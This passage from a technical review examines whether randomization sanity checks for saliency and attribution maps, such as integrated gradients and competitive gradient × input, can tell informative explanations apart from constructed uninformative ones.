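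Sundararajan and Taly made two corrections. In the first, they kept absolute scores but compared only the pixels that were not black. They randomized a convolutional network with three hidden layers from the output down and averaged over 50 images. The correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps dropped sharply when they re-initialized the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They attributed this plateau to the input factor, because once the gradient is effectively random, the map is the image times a random vector. To check, they computed the correlation between pairs of such maps and got an average of 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). By this measure, the trained and randomized networks' maps are about as similar as two maps made by multiplying the same image by random vectors.

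That supports their claim that integrated gradients responds to the weights. But the plateau would have been the same if the trained network's map had also been the image multiplied by noise.

The second correction kept the signs and included every pixel, which lowered the correlation to 0.0. The zeros no longer inflate the correlation because they lie in the middle of the ranking, with positive scores above them and negative scores below.

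Randomizing the network also changed the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores on separate channels, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero. In integrated gradients, that sum equals the logit for the image minus the logit for the baseline, and the logit for the original label fell as randomization proceeded.

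An empty map can reproduce this last property too. Multiplying x ⊙ u by the difference between the two logits and dividing by Σ xᵢuᵢ, provided that sum isn't zero, makes the scores add up to the correct total for any network. The map then reflects the size of the model's output, but how that total is divided among the pixels is still random.

Sundararajan and Taly wrote that they "do not show that local explanation methods are trustworthy", only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy. They tested one method on one dataset, and agreed that people look at pictures rather than correlations, so it matters how software draws the map.

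### High SSIM without any correlation

Keeping the signs doesn't always make x ⊙ u pass under SSIM. For independent maps centred on zero, the second factor of SSIM is about C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to 0 when the variances are large compared with C₂ and approaches 1 when they are small.

The scores of x ⊙ u have small variances wherever the image is dark. For scores on a scale from −1 to 1, the usual SSIM constant C₂ is 0.0036. In a dark patch where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the second factor of SSIM is 0.0036/0.0044, or 0.82. In a bright patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.04. An image with a large dark background can therefore get a high average SSIM even though the scores in every patch are independent.

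| Comparison of x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Spearman, all pixels | 0 | pass |
| Absolute Spearman, all pixels, 80% black | nearly 1 | fail |
| Absolute Spearman, non-black MNIST pixels | 0.424 | no agreed cut-off |
| SSIM, mostly dark image | high | likely fail |

### Removing the input from the map

Leaving out the multiplication is another way to find out how much of the similarity comes from the image. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual version of integrated gradients, which multiplies the averaged gradient by x − x̄, with the averaged gradient alone.

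On an Inception image classifier, the version without the input looked random from about the third step of cascading randomization, while the usual version still showed the image. SSIM with the original map was also roughly half as high without the input. The signed Spearman correlation was nearly the same for both versions, falling close to zero after the first step and staying there, as expected from the sign argument.

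The label test gave a similar result. On MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels, the digit stayed visible with the multiplier and almost disappeared without it. Gupta and Arora had seen the same leftover digit, a 3, in gradient × input maps, and removed it by making the classes compete for each pixel.

The results for text were different. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients gives every number in the list a score, and they added up those scores to get one score per token. After randomization, the median cosine similarity with the original map was close to zero for both versions. They attributed this to embeddings lacking the strong visual structure of images and to positive and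 negative scores canceling in the sum.

The formula for absolute maps also shows that, on text, the input times noise can pass even with absolute scores. If e is a token's embedding and u is a Gaussian random vector, the token's score Σ eⱼuⱼ is a Gaussian number with a standard deviation equal to the length of e. The two maps therefore share only the lengths of the embeddings. If those lengths vary by about 10% around their average, then m = 1 and s = 1.01 in suitable units, and the correlation of the absolute scores is 0.017.

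Individual comparisons are less reliable on text, however. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the Spearman correlations varied more on text than on images, though the median was still close to zero. Short inputs would produce this extra variation by chance, because the rank correlation between unrelated scores on seven tokens has a standard deviation of 0.41.

They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which helps show how much of a picture comes from the input. But removing the input x from x ⊙ u leaves only the random numbers u, which also pass the randomization check.

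### Which measure is fair

There are good reasons to keep the signs. In integrated gradients, a positive score means the pixel raised the logit and a negative score means it lowered it, so changing the sign reverses the explanation. Hedström and colleagues list taking absolute values among the preprocessing steps that can distort the weight test, because it discards this information. Binder and colleagues add that strongly activated regions tend to keep contributing strongly after the layers above them are randomized. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape, and the test penalizes this more with absolute scores than with signed ones.

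Researchers still disagree on whether to compare signed or absolute scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses signed Spearman because it captures the direction of the scores as well as their order. *Playing the network backward* uses absolute values on the grounds that sign conventions may differ between the original and randomized maps. In its tests on VGG16, ε-LRP kept the most rank structure, with a score of 0.341. The shared factor |x| may explain some of that, since ε-LRP is close to gradient × input. Absolute scores also suit the many heat maps that show only size, which hide sign changes.

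The linear model shows why neither absolute nor signed scores solve the problem. For a black baseline, the correct contributions are x ⊙ w before re-initialization and x ⊙ w′ after it, where w′ holds the new weights. This correct map can fail the test under absolute scores because both lists contain |x|. It passes under signed scores because the signs of w′ are random. But x ⊙ u passes for the same reason, even though its signs were already random on the trained network. Using signed scores to avoid unfairly failing integrated gradients therefore also allows an uninformative map to pass.

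## Maps that go blank or switch when the model is untrained

Gradient × input maps still show the photograph after the network's weights are randomized. To remove this leftover image, Gupta and Arora designed competitive gradient × input, which computes a map for every class and deletes the pixels where the chosen class does not stand out. On a randomized network, this leaves the map nearly blank.

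The idea came from looking at the maps for classes the network had not predicted. When an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained on MNIST was given a handwritten 3, the 3 was clearly visible in the gradient × input maps for "5" and "7" too. Many pixels had positive scores in every map, so those scores could hardly explain why the network predicted one digit rather than another.

### Competition between classes

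Let Sᵢ be the logit of class i and let y be the class to explain. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For every class i and every pixel j, compute the gradient × input score sᵢⱼ = xⱼ ∂Sᵢ/∂xⱼ.
2. Where the chosen class has a positive score, keep it only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel.
3. Where the chosen class has a negative score, keep it only if no other class has a lower one.
4. Set the map to zero everywhere else.

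Here is an example with three classes and four pixels, where A is the chosen class:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Class B | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Class C | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Competitive map for A | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

Class A has the highest score at pixel 1 and the lowest at pixel 3, so the map keeps both. It drops pixel 2 because B has a higher score there, and pixel 4 because B has a lower one.

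Gradient × input scores for different classes are comparable because each class's scores add up to its logit. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the image x by λ multiplies each logit S by λ, so S(λx) = λS(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x · ∇S = S, so the scores sum exactly to the logit. This isn't guaranteed in networks with bias terms, but Gupta and Arora found that on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the sum rose roughly linearly with the logit.

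They therefore treat each score as a vote. Pixel 2 gives three points to B, whose total is only 1, and two points to A, whose total is 2. Because it supports B more strongly than A, they conclude that it may have little relevance to A. That conclusion is questionable, because pixel 2 also puts A three points ahead of C. The competitive map leaves pixel 2 out, so a reader couldn't use the map to see that the pixel helped A beat C.

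### Why random gradients leave almost nothing

Gupta and Arora argue that on a randomized network each of the k classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so the chosen class keeps the pixel with probability 1/k.

This covers step 2 but leaves out step 3, which gives the chosen class a second way to keep a pixel. Suppose the k scores are independent and symmetric about zero. The highest score is negative only if all k are negative, which has probability 2^(−k). The chosen class therefore has the highest score, and a positive one, with probability (1 − 2^(−k))/k. By symmetry, it has the lowest score, and a negative one, with the same probability. The chance of survival is

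P = (2/k)(1 − 2^(−k))

| Classes | Their estimate, 1/k | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The assumption of independence is realistic because re-initializing the output layer gives each logit its own independent weights on the same activations from the layer below. For a class fixed in advance, the formula then holds exactly from the first step of cascading randomization onwards.

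How blank the map looks depends heavily on the number of classes. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, about 100 of the 50,176 pixels remain in each color channel, and the map looks blank. With the ten classes of MNIST, about 30 of the 784 pixels remain, since most of the image is already black. For a model that sorts scans into healthy and diseased with two logits, three quarters of the pixels would remain, and the scan would probably still be recognizable.

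### What the experiments found

Gupta and Arora ran the weight randomization test on VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs. The gradient × input map still showed the bird in the photograph after they re-initialized any single layer, and after cascading randomization of several blocks. The competitive map was almost blank after they re-initialized any single layer, including the output layer. It was also blank when they plotted absolute scores, so passing the test does not depend on keeping the signs.

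They then added the same competition to LRP on VGG-16, a slightly smaller classifier. Ordinary LRP still showed the bird after several blocks were randomized, and the competitive version removed much of it, though not all.

For the label test, they trained AlexNet on MNIST with shuffled labels to more than 98% training accuracy. The digit 3 stayed visible in the gradient × input map but disappeared from the competitive map. On properly trained networks, they judged the competitive maps to be about as good as gradient × input maps.

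They made all of these comparisons by eye, on a handful of images. Similarity scores would have helped, but only if used carefully. SSIM gives a score of 1 to any patch that is blank in both maps, so two sparse maps can score high even if no pixel is highlighted in both.

### Why a trained network keeps its map

Competition does not wipe out the map of a trained network, although the 1/k argument implies that it should. Gupta and Arora argue that this is because a trained network's gradient is not random relative to the image. The gradient's product with the image has to equal the logit, and in an accurate network the chosen logit is often two or four times as large as the others.

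They model this by treating the gradient g₁ and the image x as random vectors with n entries and about unit length, with the condition that g₁ · x is at least δ. They measured δ at 0.1 to 0.2 for the chosen class on real data. For unrelated vectors with n = 10,000, g₁ · x would be only about 0.01.

They then add the gradient g₂ of one rival class, which overlaps substantially with g₁ on half of the pixels and is unrelated to it on the other half. The overlapping half represents features that both classes use and contributes about half of δ. The rival's scores there add up to about δ/4, because the two gradients agree only partly. In simulations, the scores that survived competition still added up to a constant fraction of δ/2 in each half. The map therefore keeps some of the shared features and some of the distinctive ones.

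This explains how much of the logit survives better than it explains how many pixels do. Every class's score at a given pixel contains the same factor xⱼ, so wherever the image isn't black, the gradients alone determine whether the pixel stays. A correlation between gradient and image therefore increases the sum of the surviving scores, but not the number of surviving pixels. If the chosen class's gradients were statistically like those of the other 999 classes, a trained network would also keep at most about 0.2% of its pixels.

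More pixels would survive if the chosen class had larger gradients than the other classes. With a thousand classes and Gaussian gradients, about 11% of pixels would survive if the chosen class's gradients were twice the size of the others'. Gupta and Arora come close to this explanation when they note that each class concentrates its scores on a subset of pixels. If each subset held a fifth of the pixels, two classes would compete on only 4% of them. But the chosen class has 999 rivals, and at least one of them would often have strong scores at the same pixel. Gupta and Arora do not report what share of pixels survives on a trained network.

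### The same competition with random scores

We can test how much the competition itself contributes to passing the check by running it on scores that contain no information about the model's decision. For each class i, we draw a separate random vector uᵢ, seeded with a hash of the weights, and replace gradient × input with x ⊙ uᵢ, the input-times-noise map from the previous section. We then keep a pixel only where the chosen class has the most extreme score.

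The resulting map passes the randomization check because re-initializing the weights changes the hash, which changes which pixels survive. On ImageNet, the maps before and after re-initialization share less than one surviving pixel per color channel on average. However, the map is nearly blank even on the trained network, so it would not convince anyone.

A small change fixes that: multiplying each class's random scores by the softmax probability of that class. When a trained network gives the chosen class a probability of 0.95, that class's scores are much larger than the others, so the map keeps almost every pixel and looks like a grainy copy of the photograph. After the experimenter re-initializes the output layer, the chosen class's probability is rarely larger than the rest, and the photograph disappears from the map. The competitive map does the same in the VGG-19 experiment, and here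 the map uses only the confidence in each class from the network's output.

These results don't show that competitive gradient × input is uninformative. It uses the network's actual gradients, and in a linear model each score it keeps is the pixel's true contribution to the logit. But the random version shows that passing the tests is weak evidence, because competition among many classes will blank out any scores that behave like independent noise. Better evidence would come from altering the pixels that survive competition in a trained network's map and measuring the effect on its output, which Gupta and Arora did not do. They did note that randomizing a layer or training on corrupted labels changes a network drastically, and they called for subtler checks.

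### A map that switches

A designer who knows about the two tests can pass them without any scores from the model at all. Consider this hypothetical method, which first measures the network's accuracy on labelled images that it did not see in training:

- If the accuracy is at least 50%, return the output of an edge detector applied to the image.
- Otherwise, return random noise.

On MNIST, a trained network is far above the accuracy threshold, so the method returns an outline of the digit. A network with random weights classifies about 10% of digits correctly, so the method returns noise. With 1,000 held-out digits, the standard deviation of that accuracy is about one percentage point, which makes it practically impossible for the method to return the wrong map. The outline and the noise are unrelated, so the method passes the weight randomization test. In cascading randomization, the map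 changes at the first step, because randomizing the output layer reduces accuracy to chance.

The method also passes the label test, because the accuracy check uses new images. A network that has memorized shuffled labels can only guess on those, so its map is noise.

The outline would also convince many viewers, since some real attribution maps look much like an edge detector's output. Multiplying the image by that output produced a striking resemblance too. Adebayo and colleagues add that the edges can coincide with whatever seems relevant to the predicted class.

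Edges appear in these maps partly because convolutional networks produce them even without training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. Pixels in a uniform area have the same pattern of active ReLUs and so the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map.

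The switching map shows only whether the network is accurate. Two accurate classifiers get the same map for the same photograph, even if one separates wolves from huskies by the animal's face and the other by the snow behind it.

It also passes controls that expose other empty maps. The map stays the same when the experimenter runs the method twice on a trained network, swaps hidden units (which leaves accuracy unchanged), or retrains the network from a new random start. Randomizing part of the network can leave the map unchanged only if that part is a single layer the network can largely do without, because accuracy may then stay above 50%.

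An attribution method normally receives a model and an image, not a labelled test set, so the designer could make the switch depend on confidence instead, showing the edges whenever the highest softmax probability exceeds, say, 0.9. This usually works in the weight test, because a freshly initialized network tends to spread its probability over the classes.

Confidence is less reliable in the label test. Training penalizes a network by −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the assigned label, and this pushes p towards 1 whether the label is true or shuffled. A network that has memorized shuffled labels may then be as confident about a new digit as one trained on true labels, even though it is right only one time in ten. If so, the method shows the same edges for both networks and fails the test.

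| Network | Accuracy on new images | Confidence | Switch on accuracy | Switch on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | high | high | edges | edges |
| Random weights | guessing | usually low | noise | usually noise |
| Shuffled labels | guessing | may be high | noise | may be edges |

The designer can avoid the problem by storing a hundred labelled digits in the software. A network that guesses would get about ten of them right, with a standard deviation of three, which is still far below 50.

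### How published work presents a pass

Although nobody is likely to publish a switching map as a serious method, it matters because many papers treat passing the randomization check as support for claims that the switching map would also satisfy.

Some papers present passing as a strength of their method. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues) has "sanity preserving" in its title and says that its maps easily pass. It conjectures that a map will always pass if it only resizes and combines signals from inside the model by simple interpolation. But hash-seeded noise also comes entirely from inside the model, so a signal's origin does not make it informative. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) runs both tests to assess the "robustness and credibility" of its method.

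According to *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), the tests "assess the faithfulness of an explanation beyond visual evaluation". The paper's narrower conclusion, that its own maps are sensitive to the model's parameters, is better supported, because the maps' correlation with the originals fell as randomization proceeded over 1,000 ImageNet images.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, re-initialized their image model from the last layer backward and found absolute correlations below 0.5 between the maps before and after. They infer that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow from the low correlations, but they have better grounds for the claim. Their model computes each class score as a sum of contributions from image patches, and the map displays those contributions. They also inserted and deleted regions in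 order of score and measured how the output changed.

*LAYER* (2025) looks for the tissue layers that drive a model's detection of a form of low back pain. It re-initialized the model, found that the average size of the scores dropped significantly, and took this as confirmation that the scores rely on learned weights rather than arbitrary patterns. But an edge detector's output multiplied by the model's logit would also fade whenever random weights gave smaller logits. A doctor would want to know how the tissue layers rank, and a drop in average size doesn't show whether that ranking changed.

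*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) presents two checks as tests of "explanation fidelity". One re-initializes ten randomly selected layers. The other shuffles the image's pixels, and a method passes if its map changes. An edge detector passes the shuffling check easily, because shuffling destroys the old edges and creates new ones.

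*Hidden Monotonicity* gives both interpretations of the weight test. It introduces the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool", then says that low similarity demonstrates strong dependence on "the model's actual decision process". It also reports a poor result for one of its own methods, SplitLRP, whose maps kept a Spearman correlation of about 1 after the last three layers were randomized.

*qZACH-ViT* uses the test more narrowly, as a reason to doubt other results. Two of the methods it compared, including the masking method RISE, scored well on input-perturbation tests. But their maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of almost 1, so the paper treats those scores with caution.

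The weather model in *GNN-VIEW* has a direct connection from the target variable's value six hours earlier to the output, so a faithful map may keep part of its pattern even when the learned weights are random. Partly for this reason, *GNN-VIEW* compares every result with reference control conditions rather than relying on the raw figures alone.

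## Gradients of a function that plays no part in the decision

The plain gradient passes both randomization tests and, unlike the noise and switching maps, comes directly from the network, but it can still be uninformative. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a logit's gradient can consist almost entirely of the gradient of a function that has no effect on the network's probabilities.

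### Adding the same function to every logit

Suppose a classifier has logits f₁(x), …, f_C(x), which softmax turns into the probabilities pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit:

1. The new probability of class i is exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g).
2. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(g) · exp(fᵢ), the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator.
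3. The factor cancels, which leaves the old pᵢ.
4. The gradient of the new logit is ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

This property is called the shift invariance of softmax. The old and new networks give the same probabilities for every image, so they have the same accuracy and training loss. Their logit gradients can differ by any amount, because g was arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

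Consider a classifier with two input features and the logits x₁ and 0. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−x₁)), so the decision depends on x₁ alone. Now add g = 100x₂ to both logits:

| | Logit | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | x₁ + 100x₂ | (1, 100) |
| Class 2 | 100x₂ | (0, 100) |

The map for class 1 gives x₂ a score 100 times that of x₁, although x₂ affects neither probability. It still gives x₁ the correct score of 1, though this would look faint in a heat map. The map for class 2 is entirely misleading because it gives zero to x₁, the only feature that matters, and the only nonzero score to x₂.

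A deletion test can have the same flaw if it measures the logit. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers both logits by 100 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which remove pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy.

### Running the two tests

Two features are too few for a useful rank correlation, so suppose the image has many pixels. Let ∇g be unrelated to the classifier's other gradients and typically 100 times as large. The gradient's result on the weight test then depends on whether re-initialization changes g.

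If g's weights are part of the network and the experimenter re-initializes them with the other weights, the new ∇g is unrelated to the old one. The map is nearly all ∇g, so its correlation with the original map falls to about zero, and the method passes. In the small example, (1, 100) might become (−0.5, −80).

If g stays fixed, the map changes from (1, 100) to (−0.5, 100). On the larger image, the correlation between the two maps is k/(1 + k), where k is the variance of ∇g divided by that of the rest of the map. Here k is 10,000, so the correlation is 0.9999 and the method fails the randomization check.

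The trained network's map is equally misleading in both cases. The test result depends on where g's weights are stored.

Binder and colleagues analyze a similar sum in networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. They write such a network as one part that randomization changes plus one that it doesn't. When they re-initialized a single layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier, the map barely changed, because most of the signal went through the skip connection. The unchanged part of that network contributed to the decision, so a faithful map should have stayed similar. An experimenter can't tell from a high similarity score whether the unchanged part is essential or, like g, irrelevant.

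The label test depends on a similar detail. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training puts no pressure on a classifier to relate logit shifts to image features in any systematic way. The derivative of the −log p training loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ − tᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A weight v that appears only in g moves every logit equally, so the derivative of the loss with respect to v is

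(∂g/∂v) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) = (∂g/∂v) · (1 − 1) = 0

Training therefore leaves v at its random starting value, apart from any weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights towards zero. The gradient passes if the network for the shuffled labels starts from new random weights, which give it a new g, but fails if both networks start from the same weights and so keep the same g.

### A separate random network

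A designer can get a similar map without modifying the classifier. The method hashes the classifier's weights, uses the hash to seed a second network R with random weights, and returns R's input gradient, ∇R, as the map. Randomizing the classifier's weights or retraining it on shuffled labels changes the hash, which changes R and the map. If R's output weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, the signed correlation between the old and new maps averages zero, as it does after re-initializing a classifier's output layer.

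Unlike hash-seeded noise, ∇R responds to the image. If R is convolutional, its gradient tends to change at edges, as in the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analyzed, so the map looks more like a real explanation than noise does. But two random networks may mark the same edges, which could hurt the designer by keeping SSIM or the absolute correlation above zero.

The fault here is in the method, which does not use the classifier's output. Adding R to every logit puts the fault in the network instead. Ordinary gradient software then works correctly but still returns mostly ∇R, provided R's gradients are large enough. Swapping hidden units reveals the fault in the hashed version but not in the altered network, because the altered network's logits and gradients stay the same.

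### Why ordinary gradients look structured

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight sensible parts of an image in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the classifier as a model of what images look like. Define a joint probability density

p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, then ∇fᵢ = ∇ log p(x | y = i). The logit gradient therefore describes how to make the image more typical of class i, according to the density hidden in the network. Adding g changes which images this density treats as typical overall, but not how it divides a given image among the classes.

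They hypothesized that gradients look structured when the hidden density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which pushes the gradient of the hidden log-density towards that of the real data. Another did roughly the opposite ("anti-score-matching"), and a third penalized large gradients.

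They then generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient to raise a chosen logit. They used a separately trained classifier to test whether each image belonged to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
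| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

Srinivas and Fleuret measured the quality of the maps by replacing the lowest-scored pixels with the image's mean pixel value and recording the classifier's accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalized networks did best and the anti-score-matched one did worst. But these networks might tolerate missing pixels better, so they ran a second experiment in which they used all four sets of gradients to explain the same ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks identified that network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

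This result is a problem for the view that a logit gradient describes one particular network. It is consistent with the idea that the useful structure comes from the images, but it could also arise because the ordinary network's own gradients are noisy.

The hypothesis itself has weaker support. All three interventions also change how smooth the network is, and the gradient penalty produced the most recognizable images without explicitly modeling the data. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that its hidden density matches the data. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce such a match.

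Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) revise this account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attributing the structure to robustness against unrealistic changes. They treat realistic images as a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and prove that, for very small noise, a model's gradient lies close to this surface exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to changes that move an image off it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Moderate robustness training reversed this and made the gradients look more like the data, but too much reduced both accuracy and the resemblance. Their theorem concerns the classifier's output probabilities, so adding g to the logits doesn't affect it.

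### Removing g

The obvious reply is to explain something that g can't change. The logarithm of a probability is log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and its gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and (Σⱼ pⱼ)∇g to the second. The probabilities sum to one, so the two additions cancel. g also cancels in the difference between two logits, because (fᵢ + g) − (fₖ + g) = fᵢ − fₖ.

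In the two-logit example at x₁ = 2, the first class has probability 0.88. The gradient of the log-probability is (0.12, 0) for the first class and (−0.88, 0) for the second. The gradient of the logit difference is (1, 0). All three correctly give x₂ a score of zero.

On the larger image, with unrelated gradients before and after re-initialization, the weight test gives these correlations:

| Map | g re-initialized | g left fixed |
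|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one logit | about 0, pass | 0.9999, fail |
| Gradient of a logit difference | about 0, pass | about 0, pass |

The repair works, but the misleading map and the repaired one get the same score on the randomization test when g is re-initialized. A better control is to add a known g to every logit of the trained network and compute the map again. This doesn't change the network's behavior, so any change in the map is a fault. Adding g changes the logit gradient but not the gradients of log-probabilities or logit differences.

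In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) make the same argument for the gradient of the probability itself. They warn that two training runs could produce networks that give the same probabilities around an image but rank two pixels in opposite orders by logit gradient. For a single image and class, ∇pᵢ = pᵢ∇ log pᵢ, so the gradients of the probability and its logarithm rank the pixels identically.

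That does not hold for integrated gradients, because p varies along the path from the baseline to the input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. The ranking of prompt tokens for a generated token's probability had a Spearman correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking for its log-probability.

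The attributions for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57. The two scores differ by log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which is the same for every token the model could have chosen. Although no g had been added to this model, this shared term was enough to reorder the prompt tokens substantially.

### What the repair leaves open

After removing g, we still have to choose which classes the explanation should compare. In *"Why Not Other Classes?"*, Wang and Wang subtract the rival classes' maps, weighted by their probabilities, from the target class's map. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments on nine ImageNet classifiers in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They changed each image slightly in the direction given by a map. The plain logit gradient raised the logit, while the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, as did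 subtracting only the strongest rival's gradient.

Subtracting the average over all rivals also cancels g, but on a classifier of 200 bird species it produced maps extremely similar to those from the plain logit gradient. A function shared equally by all classes therefore seems to have mattered little there, and the larger problem was features shared by a few leading candidates. Eriksson and colleagues blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM scored as positive for the second most likely species. That species' probability relative to the top species rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit map and to 0.759 with the contrastive map.

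*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching formula for Grad-CAM without its final step, which removes negative values. The map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit map and each other class's logit map, so anything common to all the logit maps cancels.

Language models can have a much larger shared part. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100. A constant offset has no gradient, but LRP distributes the logit's value over the input, so its scores would mostly explain the offset. The paper therefore subtracts the average logit or uses a logit difference. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also uses the logit difference between the wrong token a model chose and a plausible alternative.

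Confident predictions create a numerical problem. The gradient of the log-probability can be rewritten as

∇ log pᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) · (∇fᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} αⱼ∇fⱼ), where αⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ)

As pᵢ approaches 1, the first factor shrinks towards zero. In exact arithmetic, this scales down the whole map without changing the ranking. On a computer, rounding can make pᵢ exactly 1, which sets the whole map to zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) still explains raw logits, partly because gradients through softmax vanish on confident predictions.

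Log-odds, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), are an alternative to raw logits. Their gradient is the second factor above, which is also Wang and Wang's weighted contrast. It removes g without the shrinking factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends log-odds for this reason in a related problem, tracing a model's output back to its training examples.

It is less clear which score gives better maps in practice. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that average along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, and path methods with logits. For plain gradient methods, the better score varied. Lerma and Lucas argued mainly from the mathematics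 and a few example maps, so the benchmark is stronger evidence about performance, at least on its own task.

Even a gradient without g can rank pixels badly. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested gradients of the loss, which for the labelled class is −log p and so excludes g. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the highest-scored pixels and others on images that kept only the lowest-scored. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-scored pixels gave better accuracy whenever the images kept less than about 30% of their pixels. The new networks may have relied on different features from the original ones, which weakens the result, but robustly trained networks did not show this reversal under the same procedure. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a model can be altered so that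 its loss gradients are misleading while its loss hardly changes.

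## Maps that depend only on the predicted class or the training labels

The misleading gradients in the previous section come from the network's own calculations. Two hypothetical maps use much less, one only the class that the network predicts and the other only the training data.

### A stored picture of the predicted class

Suppose a designer averages the MNIST training images of each digit and stores the ten blurry pictures. To explain an image, the method runs the network and returns the stored picture of the predicted digit. A handwritten 3 gets the average 3, which has high scores roughly where the strokes are and looks like a plausible heat map. Every other image that the network classifies as a 3 gets the same map.

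In the weight test, the map changes whenever the predicted class changes. With ten equally common classes, an unrelated new prediction matches the old one a tenth of the time, so the map changes for nine images out of ten. An untrained network may assign nearly every image to one class, but this share stays the same. If it classifies every image as a 7, only the tenth of images that the trained network also classified as a 7 keep their map.

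The label test gives the same figure, because a network that has memorized shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images. Fewer maps change when one class dominates. If 95% of scans are healthy, shuffling the labels keeps that proportion, and the retrained network might classify a random 95% of new scans as healthy. It would then give the same prediction as an accurate network on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of scans, so most maps would stay the same.

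The similarity measure also has to register the change. The average 3 and the average 7 share black margins, which raises their correlation. The designer can remove the common part by subtracting the mean of all ten pictures from each one. Suppose the resulting pictures all have the same variance V:

1. The ten pictures now sum to zero at every pixel, so the covariances of any one picture with all ten, including itself, also sum to zero.
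2. Its covariance with itself is V, so the other nine average −V/9.
3. The average correlation between the pictures of two different digits is therefore −1/9.
4. Over the whole test, the average correlation is (1/10)(1) + (9/10)(−1/9) = 0, the same as for pure noise.

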